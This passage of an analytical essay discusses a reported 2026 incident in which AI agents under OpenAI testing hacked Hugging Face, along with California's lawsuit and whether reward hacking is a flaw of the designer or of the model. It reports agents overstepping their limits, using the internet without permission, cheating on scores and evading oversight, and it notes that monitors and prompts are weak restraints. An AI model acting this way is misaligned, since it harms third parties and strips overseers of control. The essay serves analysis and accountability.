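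OpenAI had also left out protections that it gives its customers. In tests after the attack, the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. During the original tests, OpenAI did not run the monitors it already used elsewhere. It says their current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what this meant.

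A more than 100-fold reduction is strong evidence that the designer's choices affected the outcome, but it doesn't show that the models were sound without the protections. Even if the missing protections explain the failures, an engineer would still want to know why the models needed them.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California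 AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

The complaint also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with the claim that the attack was foreseeable if it refers to the details of the attack rather than the general risk. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a check that didn't exist, and the agents relied on security flaws that were unknown at the time. But a company that knows its models cheat, and has them practise breaking into computers, can predict that some of them may try to get out. The warning in May made that risk more specific.

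Boone reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a fair objection to treating OpenAI as uniquely careless, but a poor answer on foreseeability, because OpenAI could foresee a danger that every laboratory has identified. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that METR and similar organizations have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. ImpossibleBench found weaknesses in both methods in 2025.

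It is also unclear how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to the account OpenAI published in August, its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, its staff linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, and it then notified the company. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 16. The answer matters for judging OpenAI's oversight, and a court may have to settle it.

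### A responsible designer and a defective model

One argument is that the designer is still at fault, because a model's tendency to exploit scores comes from its training, and the designer chose the texts, tasks, rewards and safeguards. If training rewards a model for ignoring what it knows about people's intentions, the designer has made the same mistake as with a model that lacks that knowledge. OpenAI's finding that training reinforced cheating fits this argument. So do the large effects of clearer instructions, an exit from impossible tasks and the permission given in inoculation prompting, since the designer controlled all of these.

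On this view, it makes no difference that a model can describe the right behaviour. A chess program can contain every rule of good sportsmanship and still play only to win. Someone who wants a system to act on this information has to train it to do so.

The opposing argument is that a language model's tendency to cheat can reasonably be called a defect of the model, because correcting the score of any one task would leave it in place. Correcting the reward and retraining would fix the bin-tipping robot, which had no general tendency to cheat and had only learned that tipping earned reward. A language model can carry what it learned into tasks with other scores. Misbehaviour in the Anthropic experiment extended well beyond the faulty tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked a company to satisfy a rule that was not in force.

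If Wang and Huang are right that evaluations will always leave something out, how a model behaves when it finds a loophole also matters more. Given the same imperfect score, one model may report the flaw while another uses it. A theory that attributes both results to the score misses this difference. Sutton and Barto's maze robot could not have reported that its reward was badly chosen, but GPT-5 could, and usually did when the instructions provided a way to do so.

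These arguments conflict less than they appear to. A car maker is responsible for faulty brakes, and calling the brakes faulty doesn't shift the blame to them. Likewise, Bonta can hold OpenAI responsible and also accept that something was wrong with its models. Of the three senses of error, California's case needs negligence, while the argument from training establishes only that the designer's choices were a cause.

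The old view held that the designer had made a mistake and that nothing was wrong with the learner. For language models, the evidence supports only the first claim. A defender of the old view can still say that the learning algorithm worked as built, by strengthening whatever earned reward, and that the defect is in the model it produced. That is accurate, but inoculation prompting shows that the same reward can produce a better or worse model depending on how the training presents it. Developers therefore have reason to study the training method as well as the reward.

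Repairing the model does not fully solve the old problem either. The graders OpenAI wants to use to encourage safe stopping also give rewards, and a model could learn to earn them by declaring difficult tasks broken. Zhong and colleagues saw a mild version of this drawback when they gave models a way to stop, since performance on the solvable tasks fell slightly.
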